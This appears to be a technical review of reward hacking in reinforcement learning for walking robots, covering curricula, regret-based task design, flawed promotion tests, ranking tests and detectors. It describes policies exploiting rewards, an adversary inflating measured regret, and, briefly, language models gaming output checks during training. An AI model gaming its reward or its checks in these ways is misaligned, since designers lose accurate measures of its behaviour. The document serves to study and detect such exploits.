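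The argument has a gap because the policy receives the command as an input. The policy could stand still when the commanded speed is 0.3 m/s and walk when it is 1 m/s, for an average reward of 0.65, which is more than it would earn by always walking. Varying the tasks is guaranteed to make an exploit earn less than the intended behavior only if the policy's inputs don't indicate which tasks reward the exploit. In practice, a single network controls the robot on every task, and learning to walk at 1 m/s probably makes walking at 0.3 m/s easier to learn. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is enough to remove the exploit.

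### Simple rewards on varied courses

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB et al., 2017) made an influential case for varied training. It argued that a strange gait is often a kind of overfitting that happens to work in one setting but fails in others. A wider range of challenges should therefore increase the difference in return between such gaits and robust ones.

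"Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments" trained simulated bodies on obstacle courses with hurdles, gaps, platforms and walls, and generated a new course for every episode. The quadruped's reward was its forward speed, plus a small bonus for staying upright and minus a small penalty for effort. No term specifically rewarded jumping or turning, but the quadruped learned to jump over gaps and steer around walls. A two-legged walker that could move only in a vertical plane learned to clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself, although its reward also included terms for body height and posture.

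Heess and colleagues then compared policies trained on hurdles with policies trained on flat ground. They changed the friction, slope and motor strength, and added rubble the policies could not sense. The policies trained on hurdles performed clearly better in some of these tests. The comparison used representative policies, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

The humanoid was less successful. Its results varied widely between seeds, and some runs produced gaits that Heess and colleagues call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". Some gaits performed worse than others, which suggests poor local optima, but others looked different and performed equally well. A gait that looks odd but crosses every obstacle loses no reward on any course, so more varied courses can't remove it. Heess and colleagues do not claim that varied environments are sufficient.

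Later work kept the varied terrain but used more complex rewards. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained ANYmal on slopes, stairs and obstacles with a nine-term reward. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Margolis, Yang and colleagues trained a quadruped on a wide range of speeds and still had to add penalties on body height and tilt, because the robot sank and leaned forward when it ran fast.

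### Sampling tasks by regret

Randomly varying the training tasks does little to prevent reward hacking if the tasks that expose an exploit are rare. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, and the goal is straight ahead in 99% of training episodes and off to one side in the other 1%. The robot can then average a reward of 0.99 by always going straight ahead, without learning to steer toward the goal.

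| Policy | Goal ahead | Goal to the side | Average, 1% to the side | Average, 50% to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives forward | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Looks for the goal, misses 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Looks for the goal, never misses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Driving forward scores only 0.01 less than the perfect policy. It also beats a policy that looks for the goal but misses it 2% of the time, so looking for goals scores higher only once the robot finds them more than 99% of the time.

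Regret is the difference between the best achievable return on a task and the return the policy gets. For the policy that always drives forward, regret is 0 when the goal is ahead and 1 when the goal is to the side. A program that favors training tasks with high regret will choose almost only side goals until the robot learns to reach them. Regret on those goals then falls, and the program moves on to the tasks that now have the highest regret.

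Picking the tasks with the highest regret would work better than picking those with the lowest return. If a wall seals off the goal, every policy earns a return of 0, so picking by low return could fill training with impossible tasks. Picking by high regret would avoid them, because their regret is 0 when no policy could have done better.

Nobody knows the best achievable return, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) proposes estimating it with a second agent. The method, PAIRED, trains three networks. The adversary creates tasks, the protagonist is the policy the designer wants to use, and the antagonist attempts the same tasks. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return over several attempts. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for increasing this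 difference and the protagonist for reducing it.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible task, because both agents fail. If the agents get more reward for faster solutions, the gap between their rewards is largest on the easiest tasks that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the tasks become harder as the protagonist improves.

In tests on hand-designed mazes, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials in one maze and 18% in a harder one. Agents trained on random layouts never reached it in either maze. Agents trained against an adversary that only tried to minimize their return reached it in 10% and 0% of trials, respectively.

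### Minimax regret and the wrong goal

The robot that always drives forward has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analysed when training permits this. They call a task distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal loses reward on it. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they proved two results:

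- **Maximizing the average return.** Suppose a share α of the training tasks are distinguishing, and training ends with a policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on the ordinary tasks and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss is at most α.
- **Minimizing the largest regret.** A policy that sees which task it faces could in principle be optimal on all of them, so the smallest possible value of the largest regret is 0. A policy within ε of that value has a regret of at most ε on every task. Whatever mixture of tasks it meets later, it loses at most ε on average.

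In the example, α is 0.01. Training that ends within 0.01 of the best average may produce a robot that only drives forward. If the largest regret is at most 0.01, the robot must reach at least 99% of the side goals. The first result shows that ordinary training can fail in this way, not that it will.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in mazes on a 15 by 15 grid. An agent sees the whole maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. In a second environment, the cheese is usually on a dish. In a third, the agent collects keys to open chests. Most of these mazes have few keys and many chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing mazes have more keys than chests, and an agent that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting them.

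With random sampling, agents in two of the environments pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the environment with the dish, the threshold was about 1%. The regret-based methods kept a store of mazes with high estimated regret and trained agents on those. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with any of these methods learned the right goal with 1% distinguishing mazes. The strongest version also made small edits to the stored mazes and used an exact solver to compute the best possible return. It worked in all three environments at every share tested, down to one distinguishing maze in 100,000.

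Most robot tasks have no exact solver. For example, nobody can calculate the best return for climbing a particular pile of rubble. Without a solver, the program used the highest return an agent had ever achieved in a maze as its estimate of the best possible return. When chests were scarce, agents rarely opened them all by luck, so the estimate was too low and the regret looked small. The method that edited mazes then did worse than random sampling in that environment. But the agents had no legs, motors or contact forces to control, so these results are weak evidence about walking.

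### How one adversary inflated regret

Measured regret is also a proxy, and a learning program can exploit it. Dharna and colleagues report that the developers of PAIRED tried the method on a simulated robotics task in which the adversary could change a joint's resistance while an agent was moving. The adversary learned to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and to make the task easier for the antagonist, and training did not work.

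Suppose both agents would earn a return of 6 under equal forces. If the adversary's interference changes the antagonist's return to 9 and the protagonist's to 2, the measured regret is 7, although the agents are equally capable. The protagonist then trains against obstacles unrelated to its weaknesses.

The researchers did not work out how the adversary told the agents apart. The agents may have started to move differently, which would have let the adversary infer from the robot's state which one it was facing. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognize.

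This doesn't always happen when an adversary controls forces. Training worked when Dennis and colleagues let the adversary apply extra torque to every joint of a simulated one-legged hopper at each step. The resulting policy coped better with changes in mass and friction than one trained against an adversary that minimized the policy's return. Dharna and colleagues give no measurements for their failed attempt, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

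In the mazes, the adversary places every block before either agent moves, and both agents get the same maze. Designers of robot tasks could take the same precaution by fixing the terrain and the schedule of pushes before the episode starts and using them for both agents.

### Terrain and command curricula

Curricula for walking robots usually make the task harder when the robot does well, which is a simpler rule than maximizing regret. Rudin and colleagues gave each of about 4,000 simulated robots a type of terrain and a level of difficulty. Stair and obstacle heights increased from 5 to 20 cm across the levels, and slopes from 0 to 25°. Each robot started in the middle of a square 8 metres wide, with one random command for the whole episode.

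A robot moved up a level if it walked off its square, and down a level if it covered less than half the distance its command required. After completing the hardest level, it moved to a random one so that the policy would not forget the easier terrain. Robots reached the top level on every type of terrain within 1,000 rounds of training, and the full run took about 20 minutes.

The promotion rule tests whether a robot can cross the terrain, so the level a robot reaches is a poor measure of how well it follows its command. The edge of the square is 4 metres from the start, and an episode lasts up to 20 seconds, so a robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s can move up a level by averaging 0.2 m/s. A robot that perfectly follows a command of 0.15 m/s covers only 3 metres and can't move up. The reward still favours accurate tracking.

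Margolis and colleagues varied the commands instead. They wanted the MIT Mini Cheetah, a 9 kg quadruped, to run at up to 4 m/s and turn at up to 5 radians per second. When they sampled commands evenly from the whole range, learning failed. Only 5% of those commands were within 1 m/s and 1 radian per second, where an untrained robot can learn to follow them.

Many of the other commands were physically impossible. As *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) explains, friction limits the product of forward speed and turning rate to about μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. With μ = 1, a robot running at 4 m/s can turn at no more than about 2.5 radians per second.

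Margolis and colleagues therefore divided the commands into a grid of cells, each covering 0.5 m/s and 0.5 radians per second. Training starts with the slow cells. When the robot's tracking reward for a command passes a threshold, the algorithm adds the neighbouring cells. The set of commands can then grow towards fast running and fast turning without including impossible combinations of the two. The physical robot reached 3.9 m/s, a record for that model of robot, and could spin on the spot at 5.7 radians per second using the same policy.

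Grid curricula are still in use. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) uses one to train policies that each specialize in a type of terrain. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* uses one with commands of up to 6 m/s and keeps each new command close to the robot's current speed.

These curricula are meant to make learning possible, but they also change how much reward each exploit earns. Under a tracking term with σ = 0.5, a robot that never moves earns an average of 0.44 per step when commanded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s, and 0.11 when they range up to 4 m/s. If a curriculum begins with slow commands, standing still therefore earns the most reward at the start of training.

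### Passing a promotion test without the skill

A policy can also advance through a curriculum without learning what the curriculum is meant to teach. *S-Cheetah* (2026), which trains a quadruped with a flexible spine, starts with 10% of the full range of commands. It widens the range of speeds when the average tracking reward exceeds 80%, and the range of turning rates when the corresponding average exceeds 60%.

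Suppose a curriculum with an 80% threshold starts with commands of up to 0.3 m/s and uses σ = 0.5. A robot that stands still would average 0.89 and pass. It would keep passing through several promotions, until the range reached about 0.43 m/s and its average dropped below the threshold.

An average can also hide complete failure on a few commands. A robot that follows 85% of its commands perfectly and earns nothing on the rest still passes. A grid curriculum is less vulnerable to this because it evaluates each region of the command range separately.

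#### The dilution bound

Bora found a more serious case while trying to teach the simulated humanoid to lift one leg. The curriculum started with a small version of the movement and enlarged it whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians (14°). The average spreads one large error over many joints and time steps, a problem Bora calls dilution.

Suppose the test covers N joints over T time steps. One joint misses its target by e* during a fraction ρ of the movement, and every other error is at most ε. The large error appears in ρT of the NT terms in the average, so it contributes ρe*/N. All the other terms together contribute at most ε, which gives

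average error ≤ ρe*/N + ε.

A test that requires the average to be below τ therefore accepts any miss smaller than

N(τ − ε)/ρ.

With N = 10, τ = 0.25, ρ = 0.3 and an invented ε of 0.04, the limit is 7 radians, more than a full turn, so no real joint could miss by enough to fail the test.

In Bora's training run, the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by about 1.03 radians (59°). By the formula, this adds only about 0.03 radians to the average error, and the logged average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians. The robot passed every promotion check, and the curriculum enlarged the movement seven times, about as fast as its rules allowed, even though both feet stayed on the floor throughout. Requiring the robot not to fall made no difference, because keeping both feet down helped it stay upright.

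A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. To reject this policy, the threshold would have to be below about 0.06 radians (3.4°), which would also reject a robot that lifts its leg properly but has an error of that size at every joint.

#### Repairs to the test

Bora proposes several changes:

- **Use the largest error.** The test should take the peak error over the joints that the movement uses, averaged over episodes. The failed leg lift then scores about 1 radian instead of 0.06.
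- **Check the outcome.** The raised foot must carry less than 1 newton for a minimum share of the lifting phase and reach a minimum height. A robot that keeps its foot on the floor can't pass, whatever its joint angles.
- **Count refusals.** A test that always gives the same answer carries no information about the skill. A policy might really be ready at every check, so a count of zero is a warning rather than proof of a fault.
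- **Check that the threshold is reachable.** Bora at one point required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the lifting phase. Played back without a policy, the half-size example movement managed only about 30%. The threshold should be no higher than the example achieves at each level.
- **Save the curriculum level with the policy.** When Bora moved on to a new training stage, the top commanded speed dropped from 1.7 to 1.0 m/s and stayed there for 2,000 rounds. The average terrain level also fell from 5.6 to 3.5. The policy was then training on easier tasks than before, although nobody had decided that it should.

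One brief slip can dominate the peak error, though averaging over episodes reduces this effect. Bora reports no refusal count for the repaired test, so it is unclear how well the repairs work. The bound follows from arithmetic and applies to any test that averages errors this way.

### Goals with a deadline

Sometimes the best fix is to give the robot a different task. A robot that has to keep a commanded speed loses reward when it slows down before a gap or pauses to climb. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) instead gave the robot ANYmal a target 1 to 5 metres away and six seconds to get there. The task reward was 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance to the target, and the robot received it only during the last second.

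The robot can choose its own route, speed and gait. Penalties for torque and jerky motion still apply, but they conflict less with the task, because a robot that moves gently gets the same reward for arriving as one that rushes. The table shows the hardest terrain that each type of policy crossed in at least 95% of simulated trials.

| Terrain | Follow a speed | Closeness rewarded at every step | Closeness rewarded in the last second |
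|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (step height) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit | 0.1 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

Rudin and colleagues compared a policy that had to reach a target by a deadline with one that was rewarded at every step and so earned more the sooner it arrived. The policy rewarded at every step moved so aggressively that they did not run it on the real robot. The policy with the deadline jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed a 0.55-metre box on the real robot, although climbing required an external motion-capture system. It also needed no bonus for keeping its feet in the air. Policies that track a speed tend to take many small steps to keep the body steady, and the deadline removes that incentive.

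The new task also allowed new exploits. If the reward period at the end of the episode is too short, the robot learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, because the episode ends before it hits the ground. Making the reward period a full second teaches the robot to stop and stand.

Another exploit came from discounting, which reduces the penalty for effort the later it occurs. With γ = 0.99 and fifty time steps a second, effort four seconds from now counts for 13% as much as effort now. The policy therefore learned to wait and then sprint to the target. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for moving slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from the target.

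Training also became less reliable. The critic had trouble predicting a reward that arrives only at the end, and changing the random seed could make a run fail. With every successful policy, the robot walked in one fixed direction relative to its body and turned around instead of walking backwards. That direction differed from run to run and did not affect the reward, but it might matter to an operator who wants the robot to go back and forth.

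#### Braking at every goal

A policy that learns to stop at one goal may keep stopping when it has several to visit. *Prepare to Turn* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated Unitree Go2 to reach a single goal and stay there, using the same kind of end-of-episode reward. The paper then gave the robot sequences of two or five goals, switching to the next goal as soon as the robot reached one. The robot had slowed to an average of 0.09 m/s by the time each goal switched.

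A policy trained on whole sequences passed its goals at 1.42 m/s in sequences of two goals and 1.33 m/s in sequences of five. The single-goal policy took about 38% longer, though both policies completed more than 99% of the sequences. These results are averages over three training seeds, with 4,096 sequences each.

The figure of 0.09 m/s may exaggerate the difference. A goal normally counted as reached if the robot was within 10 cm and 5° of it. You et al. also accepted a looser match of 50 cm and 60° if the robot was moving slower than 0.1 m/s, so any goal reached under the looser rule has a low speed by definition. The longer travel times still show that stopping added time.

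The original task rewarded the robot for standing at its goal, so braking was the right behaviour. The mistake was using the policy for a different task. Training on sequences of goals required a new reward, which the robot receives at every step for the share of goals it has already reached plus its closeness to the next one. Reaching a goal early therefore brings more reward over the rest of the episode.

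The new reward was not enough by itself. The policy completed five goals in 6.7 seconds when it observed both its current goal and the next one, but took 10.1 seconds when it observed only the current goal, longer than the single-goal policy's 9.2 seconds. Without information about which way the robot will have to turn next, it makes sense to slow down.

You et al. also tried a simpler reward for progress and for each goal reached. With it, the robot passed its goals at 2.1 m/s in the five-goal task, but it fell in 3.5% of episodes instead of 0.5% and saved no time overall. When training started with the hardest turns, the robot failed on almost every sequence of goals, so the curriculum began with short, straight sections and added sharper turns when the robot reached at least 80% of its goals. On a physical Go2, the full method was 12 to 18% faster than the single-goal policy across four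 courses, with ten trials per course.

When You et al. dropped the heading requirement and accepted any position within half a metre of a goal, the policy learned to turn early and cut corners. This is efficient in an open field, but it could make the robot hit the door frame if the goals mark the middle of a narrow doorway.

Changing goals can cause failures other than braking. *GLST* trained a quadruped on sequences of up to five goals in simulated mazes, with a memory that carried over from one goal to the next. Its final failure rate was 21%, compared with 39% when it treated each goal as a separate trip.

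### Rewards that are wrong on every task

Choosing tasks can't remove an exploit that earns reward on all of them. When Bora's reward had no term for the waist, the humanoid twisted it to the limit on every step. If twisting improves balance a little on every kind of ground, a robot trained on ten terrains has the same incentive to twist as a robot trained on one. Likewise, if a vibrating gait earns reward in simulation at every commanded speed, no choice of speeds will remove it.

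Choosing tasks by regret doesn't help, because regret is calculated from the same reward. If the twisted posture earns the highest possible return on every task, a policy that uses it has zero regret on all of them, so none are prioritized for more training.

Sampling tasks by regret can teach a policy to exploit the simulator. Suppose a simulator lets robots slide along walls. In buildings with many corners, a policy that steers carefully earns a reward of 0.8 and one that slides earns 1. In open rooms, both earn 1. The careful policy has a regret of 0.2 in the buildings with corners and 0 in the open rooms, so the program will keep training it in the buildings with corners until it learns to slide.

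Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on the distinguishing tasks, but they acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in exactly these cases. A designer writing the reward is less likely to have considered a task that almost never comes up in ordinary training, and regret-based sampling can make that task most of what the robot trains on.

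## Detecting an exploit

A designer who wants to find an exploit needs evidence from outside the reward, and some of it is available before training starts.

### Ranking imagined trips before training

The easiest test doesn't require a trained policy. A designer describes a few possible episodes, asks people to rank them, and calculates the return for each. If people clearly prefer one episode but another has a higher return, the reward has a flaw.

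Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The car that crashed had the higher return under seven of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns.

The same test works for a navigating robot. The table shows Wang and colleagues' reward for crossing city streets, calculated for a 15-metre trip at the trained policy's average speed. The calculation leaves out discounting, as Knox and colleagues do, and two smaller penalties.

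| Imagined trip | Progress | Arrival or collision | Time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 7.50 | +5 | −1.22 | 11.28 |
| Stands still for 18 seconds | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| Hits a pedestrian after 3 m | 1.50 | −5 | −0.24 | −3.74 |
| Hits a pedestrian after 7.5 m | 3.75 | −5 | −0.61 | −1.86 |
| Hits a pedestrian after 12 m | 6.00 | −5 | −0.98 | 0.02 |

Most people would rather the robot stood still than hit anyone, but a robot that hits a pedestrian after 12 metres earns more than one that never moves. A designer who tested only a collision halfway would have missed this, because standing still earns 0.06 more than that collision. Standing still also earns more than a collision after 3 metres.

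With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the return is about −0.4 for the halfway collision and about −0.8 for standing still, so even the halfway collision wrongly scores higher than standing still. PPO maximizes the discounted return, so it makes sense to check both the discounted and undiscounted returns.

Knox and colleagues also propose a stricter test, which asks how often a robot could crash before standing still would be the better policy. Let p be the share of trips on which the robot arrives, and suppose it crashes halfway on the others. Driving and standing still are equally good when

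11.28p − 1.86(1 − p) = −1.80,

which gives p ≈ 0.005. Under this reward, driving is better than standing still if the robot completes more than about one trip in 220. For standing still to be better whenever more than 1% of trips end in a crash, the collision penalty would have to be about 1,300 instead of 5.

The driving rewards did badly on this test as well. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

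Knox and colleagues accept that a penalty of 1,300 can teach an untrained robot never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, much as designers of walking robots do with energy penalties.

A trained robot can fail the test and still rarely crash. A collision ends the trip, so the robot loses the arrival bonus as well as the 5 points. Wang and colleagues' policy hit pedestrians in only 3.7% of test episodes. The low penalty matters more when the robot has to choose between a risky route and waiting.

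#### A score for the whole ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of comparison into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It looks at every pair of episodes that people have compared:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs whose order by return matches people's order, and Q is the number whose order is reversed. X is the number of pairs tied only in return, and Y is the number tied only in people's judgment. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

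Suppose people think the three collisions in the table are equally bad. The five trips form ten pairs, with P = 6, Q = 1, X = 0 and Y = 3, so the coefficient is 5/√70 ≈ 0.60. Adding a trip that earns 5.2, on which the robot stops a metre short of the goal and waits, creates five new pairs. All five are in the right order, so the coefficient rises to 0.75.

The reward has not changed, so hitting a pedestrian after 12 metres still earns more than standing still. Because every pair has equal weight, easy comparisons can hide a dangerous one, just as averaging hid the failed leg lift in Bora's promotion test. A designer should read the list of reversed pairs as well as the score.

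Exact potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, as long as both episodes in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The coefficient can also be estimated from few episodes. In a 4 by 4 grid world where an agent has to find food and water, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 episodes correlated highly with scores from 1,200. A legged robot may need more episodes because it can fail in many more ways than that agent.

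In a study, eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the grid world. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient.

A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave eleven practitioners the harder task of choosing all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Rewards from the six who saw the coefficient led to landings on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the five who saw only the returns. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

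Ranking tests can only catch behaviour that somebody thought to include, and few designers would think of a robot that glides along on vibrating feet. Muslimani and colleagues reduce this problem by taking episodes from agents they partly trained on several different rewards, because these episodes include some behaviour that nobody planned.

### Comparing reward and outcome during training

During training, a designer can log each reward term separately, along with at least one outcome that the reward doesn't include. For a walking robot, this could be the speed error in metres per second or the share of time each joint spends at its limit. If the reward keeps rising while the outcome stalls or gets worse, the robot may be exploiting the reward.

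Total reward can also rise while performance gets worse, even without an exploit. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), an AI agent tuned the training of a simulated quadruped over more than 70 experiments. In one experiment, it raised the reward weight on speed from 7 to 8 and the weight on turning from 3.5 to 4. The total reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the average velocity error also rose, from 0.263 to 0.282.

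The weights had gone up by 14% and the reward by 13%, so almost all of the increase came from the change of scale. Dividing each term by its weight before comparing runs removes this effect.

Whether a log reveals an exploit depends on which outcomes it records. Khandelwal and Gupta compared an ordinary PPO policy with another design, HIM, using the same reward and terrain. Both robots survived most episodes, so both would have looked successful if only survival had been logged. But the HIM robot survived by standing still, and its velocity error stayed above 1.4, while the PPO robot's fell below 0.3.

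In this case the reward also showed the problem, since the HIM robot earned less than 10 and the other more than 60. By the test described earlier, the HIM robot was stuck in a poor local optimum and wasn't hacking its reward. Bora's humanoid with the twisted waist would have passed both checks, and only a log of the waist angle would have revealed the twist.

#### Sudden changes

Regular checks are especially important if an exploit can appear suddenly. Bora recounts a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's network, the length of training, the precision of its actions and the noise in its observations. More capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more, earning a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. Sometimes the agent switched abruptly to a different kind of behaviour at a certain capability threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply.

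A designer who tests a reward with a small network or a short run may see no sign of an exploit that appears later. However, the experiments used simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, as well as an Atari game. None involved a legged robot, so the results don't show how often this happens in walking.

Pan and colleagues also proposed anomaly detection, in which a program compares a new policy with a trusted one and flags suspicious differences. For a robot, the trusted policy could be an older walking controller. But a better gait also differs from the old one. The Tien Kung Omni won the 400 metres with a gait that a detector would probably have flagged if it had compared the robot with a runner that swings its arms.

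*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) tested automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated bodies in MuJoCo. The detectors found 81.7% of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

The usefulness of such a detector depends on how common exploits are. If 20% of the episodes behind these figures involved hacking, the detectors would have raised a false alarm in about 5.6% of the normal episodes. If only 1% of a robot's episodes involved hacking, only about 13% of the same detectors' alarms would be correct. An engineer would still have far fewer episodes to review, but most of them would be harmless.

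Much of the recent research on detection concerns language models. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows language models' accuracy rising steeply on training problems while it stagnates or fluctuates on test problems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a shift from monitoring outputs to monitoring internal activity, because models can learn to game simple output checks. Designers can easily compare training and test results for robots too, by running each saved policy on unfamiliar terrain or in a second simulator with different contact physics.

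### Replaying the policy without noise

A training log describes the policy together with the random noise that PPO adds to its actions, and sometimes the noise produces the result.

Bora tried to teach a simulated humanoid to lift one leg. During training, a measure of foot height read 61 to 69% of its target, but when Bora replayed the policy without the training noise, the foot didn't lift at all.

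The ankle's target angle varied randomly by about 40°, compared with about 6° at the hips. This variation tipped the foot onto its toe and raised the foot's centre of mass, which was recorded as height even though the foot was carrying about 360 newtons, more than half of the robot's weight.

Noise from sampling actions can by itself push the robot's foot past a threshold in some share of the time steps. To remove this noise, an evaluator can replay the policy with each action set to the average of its distribution and measure the outcome again. Collecting more data with the noise still present would only measure that share more precisely.

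Bora also applied the repaired promotion test's 1-newton limit to this measure, so height counts only while the foot carries almost no weight. The limit is about 0.15% of the robot's weight, so a foot tipped onto its toe doesn't count. Random ankle movements can easily tilt a loaded foot, but the robot has to shift its whole body to take the weight off it.

An unloaded foot doesn't prove that the robot is standing on one leg, because hopping or falling also takes the weight off its feet. A stricter test would require the other foot to carry the robot's weight at the same time and the robot to stay upright afterwards.

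### Pushing every robot at the same moment

A test can mislead even when the policy has no exploit. To measure how well a robot withstands pushes, engineers often start many simulated copies together, wait for them to settle into a walk, and push them all at once. In Bora's test of this kind, a push that changed each robot's speed by 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of the robots, but a 2.0 m/s push from the same side knocked over only 50%.

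The cause was that the copies had started together, so they were all at about the same point in their stride when the push arrived. A push that hits a robot with its weight on one foot can be much more dangerous than the same push half a step later, and the worst moment may differ between weak and strong pushes. The test had measured the fall rate at only one point in the stride, but Bora had read it as the rate for walking in general.

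Suppose a stride takes 0.8 seconds and a certain push knocks the robot over only if it arrives within a particular 0.2-second part of the stride. If pushes arrive at random times, 25% of the robots fall. If they all arrive at the same point in the stride, either every robot falls or none does.

If all the robots are at the same point in their stride, using more of them makes the measured fall rate look more reliable without bringing it closer to the average over the whole stride. With 32 robots, a measured fall rate of 88% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With 3,200 robots, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, but the bias from measuring at only one point in the stride remains.

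Bora fixed the test by pushing each robot at its own random time within a one-second window. The strange order and a large difference between pushes from the left and right both disappeared. The corrected results below combine four push directions, with tests on 32 robots. Training used pushes of up to 0.5 m/s.

| Push | Falls while walking at 0.6 m/s | Falls while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
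| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

Stronger pushes now cause more falls, as expected. But the differences between neighbouring rows can be small, and chance could explain the rise from 27 to 35%.

A one-second window may also leave some bias. In the invented example with the 0.8-second stride, the window covers one whole stride and the first quarter of the next, so it counts the first quarter of the stride twice. If the true fall rate is 25%, the test gives 40% when the robot is vulnerable during that quarter and 20% when it is vulnerable at another time. Making the window an exact multiple of the stride duration removes this error, and a ten-second window reduces it to about one percentage point.

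#### Any direction and every direction

Bora found another mistake in how the test summarized its results. The program found the strongest push that caused no falls from a single direction, then reported it as though the robot could survive that push from every direction. In one case, the program reported no falls although 38% of the robots fell when the push came from another side.

The correct summary is based on the strongest push the robot survives in each direction, and is the smallest of these values. If a robot survives pushes of up to 2.0 m/s from the front but only 0.5 m/s from the left, the summary is 0.5 m/s, the strongest push it survives from both directions.

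Even the correct summary is less certain with fewer trials. If none of 32 robots falls, the true fall rate could still be as high as about 9% (95% upper confidence limit).

### What video and hardware trials miss

Most designers also watch the robot. Video helps them catch obviously wrong behaviour, such as a robot sliding along on its hips. Knox and colleagues warn that subtle loopholes are harder to find this way, because they limit a policy's performance without dominating its behaviour.

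When an observer notices suspicious behaviour, the designer can imagine a copy of the episode changed just enough to remove that behaviour, then calculate the return of each version. If the original earns more, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. For example, if a delivery robot brushes against a wall, the designer can compare the trip's return with that of the same trip half a metre further from the wall. The comparison is valid only if the changed episode is physically possible.

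Some exploits barely show on video. A simulated robot that vibrates its feet 25 times a second can look still in a 25-frame-per-second video, because every frame shows the feet in the same position. Pushing every robot at the same point in its stride has the same flaw, since it tests only one point in a repeating motion. Video also doesn't show torque, so wasted effort is easy to miss.

A trial on hardware is the most direct test for simulator exploits. One such trial exposed an exploit when the physical ant robot failed to slide forward on its jittering feet. But a hardware trial can't rule out a flawed reward. A robot that stands still in simulation to avoid penalties will also stand still in the laboratory, and the trial will confirm only that the policy transfers.

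Hardware trials are also few. Qian and colleagues' navigation policy reached the goal in all 20 of its hardware trials, but a policy that failed 13% of the time would have about a 6% chance of doing the same.

The most suspicious policies may never be tested on a robot. Mahankali et al. and Escontrela et al. both kept policies off hardware because they looked unsafe in simulation. This protects the equipment, but it means published hardware results come mostly from policies that had already passed a visual check.

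It is hard to know how often these checks fail. According to Dharna and colleagues, researchers seldom document unexpected behaviour formally and mostly share it by word of mouth. Papers usually omit exploits that someone noticed and fixed during development.

### When a program writes or tunes the reward

Language models can now write and tune rewards, which takes over much of the trial and error that designers used to do by hand. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. The search works as follows:

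1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. PPO trains a policy on each reward that runs without errors.
3. A separate task score, F, rates each policy.
4. The language model receives the best reward, its score and a log of each reward term during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

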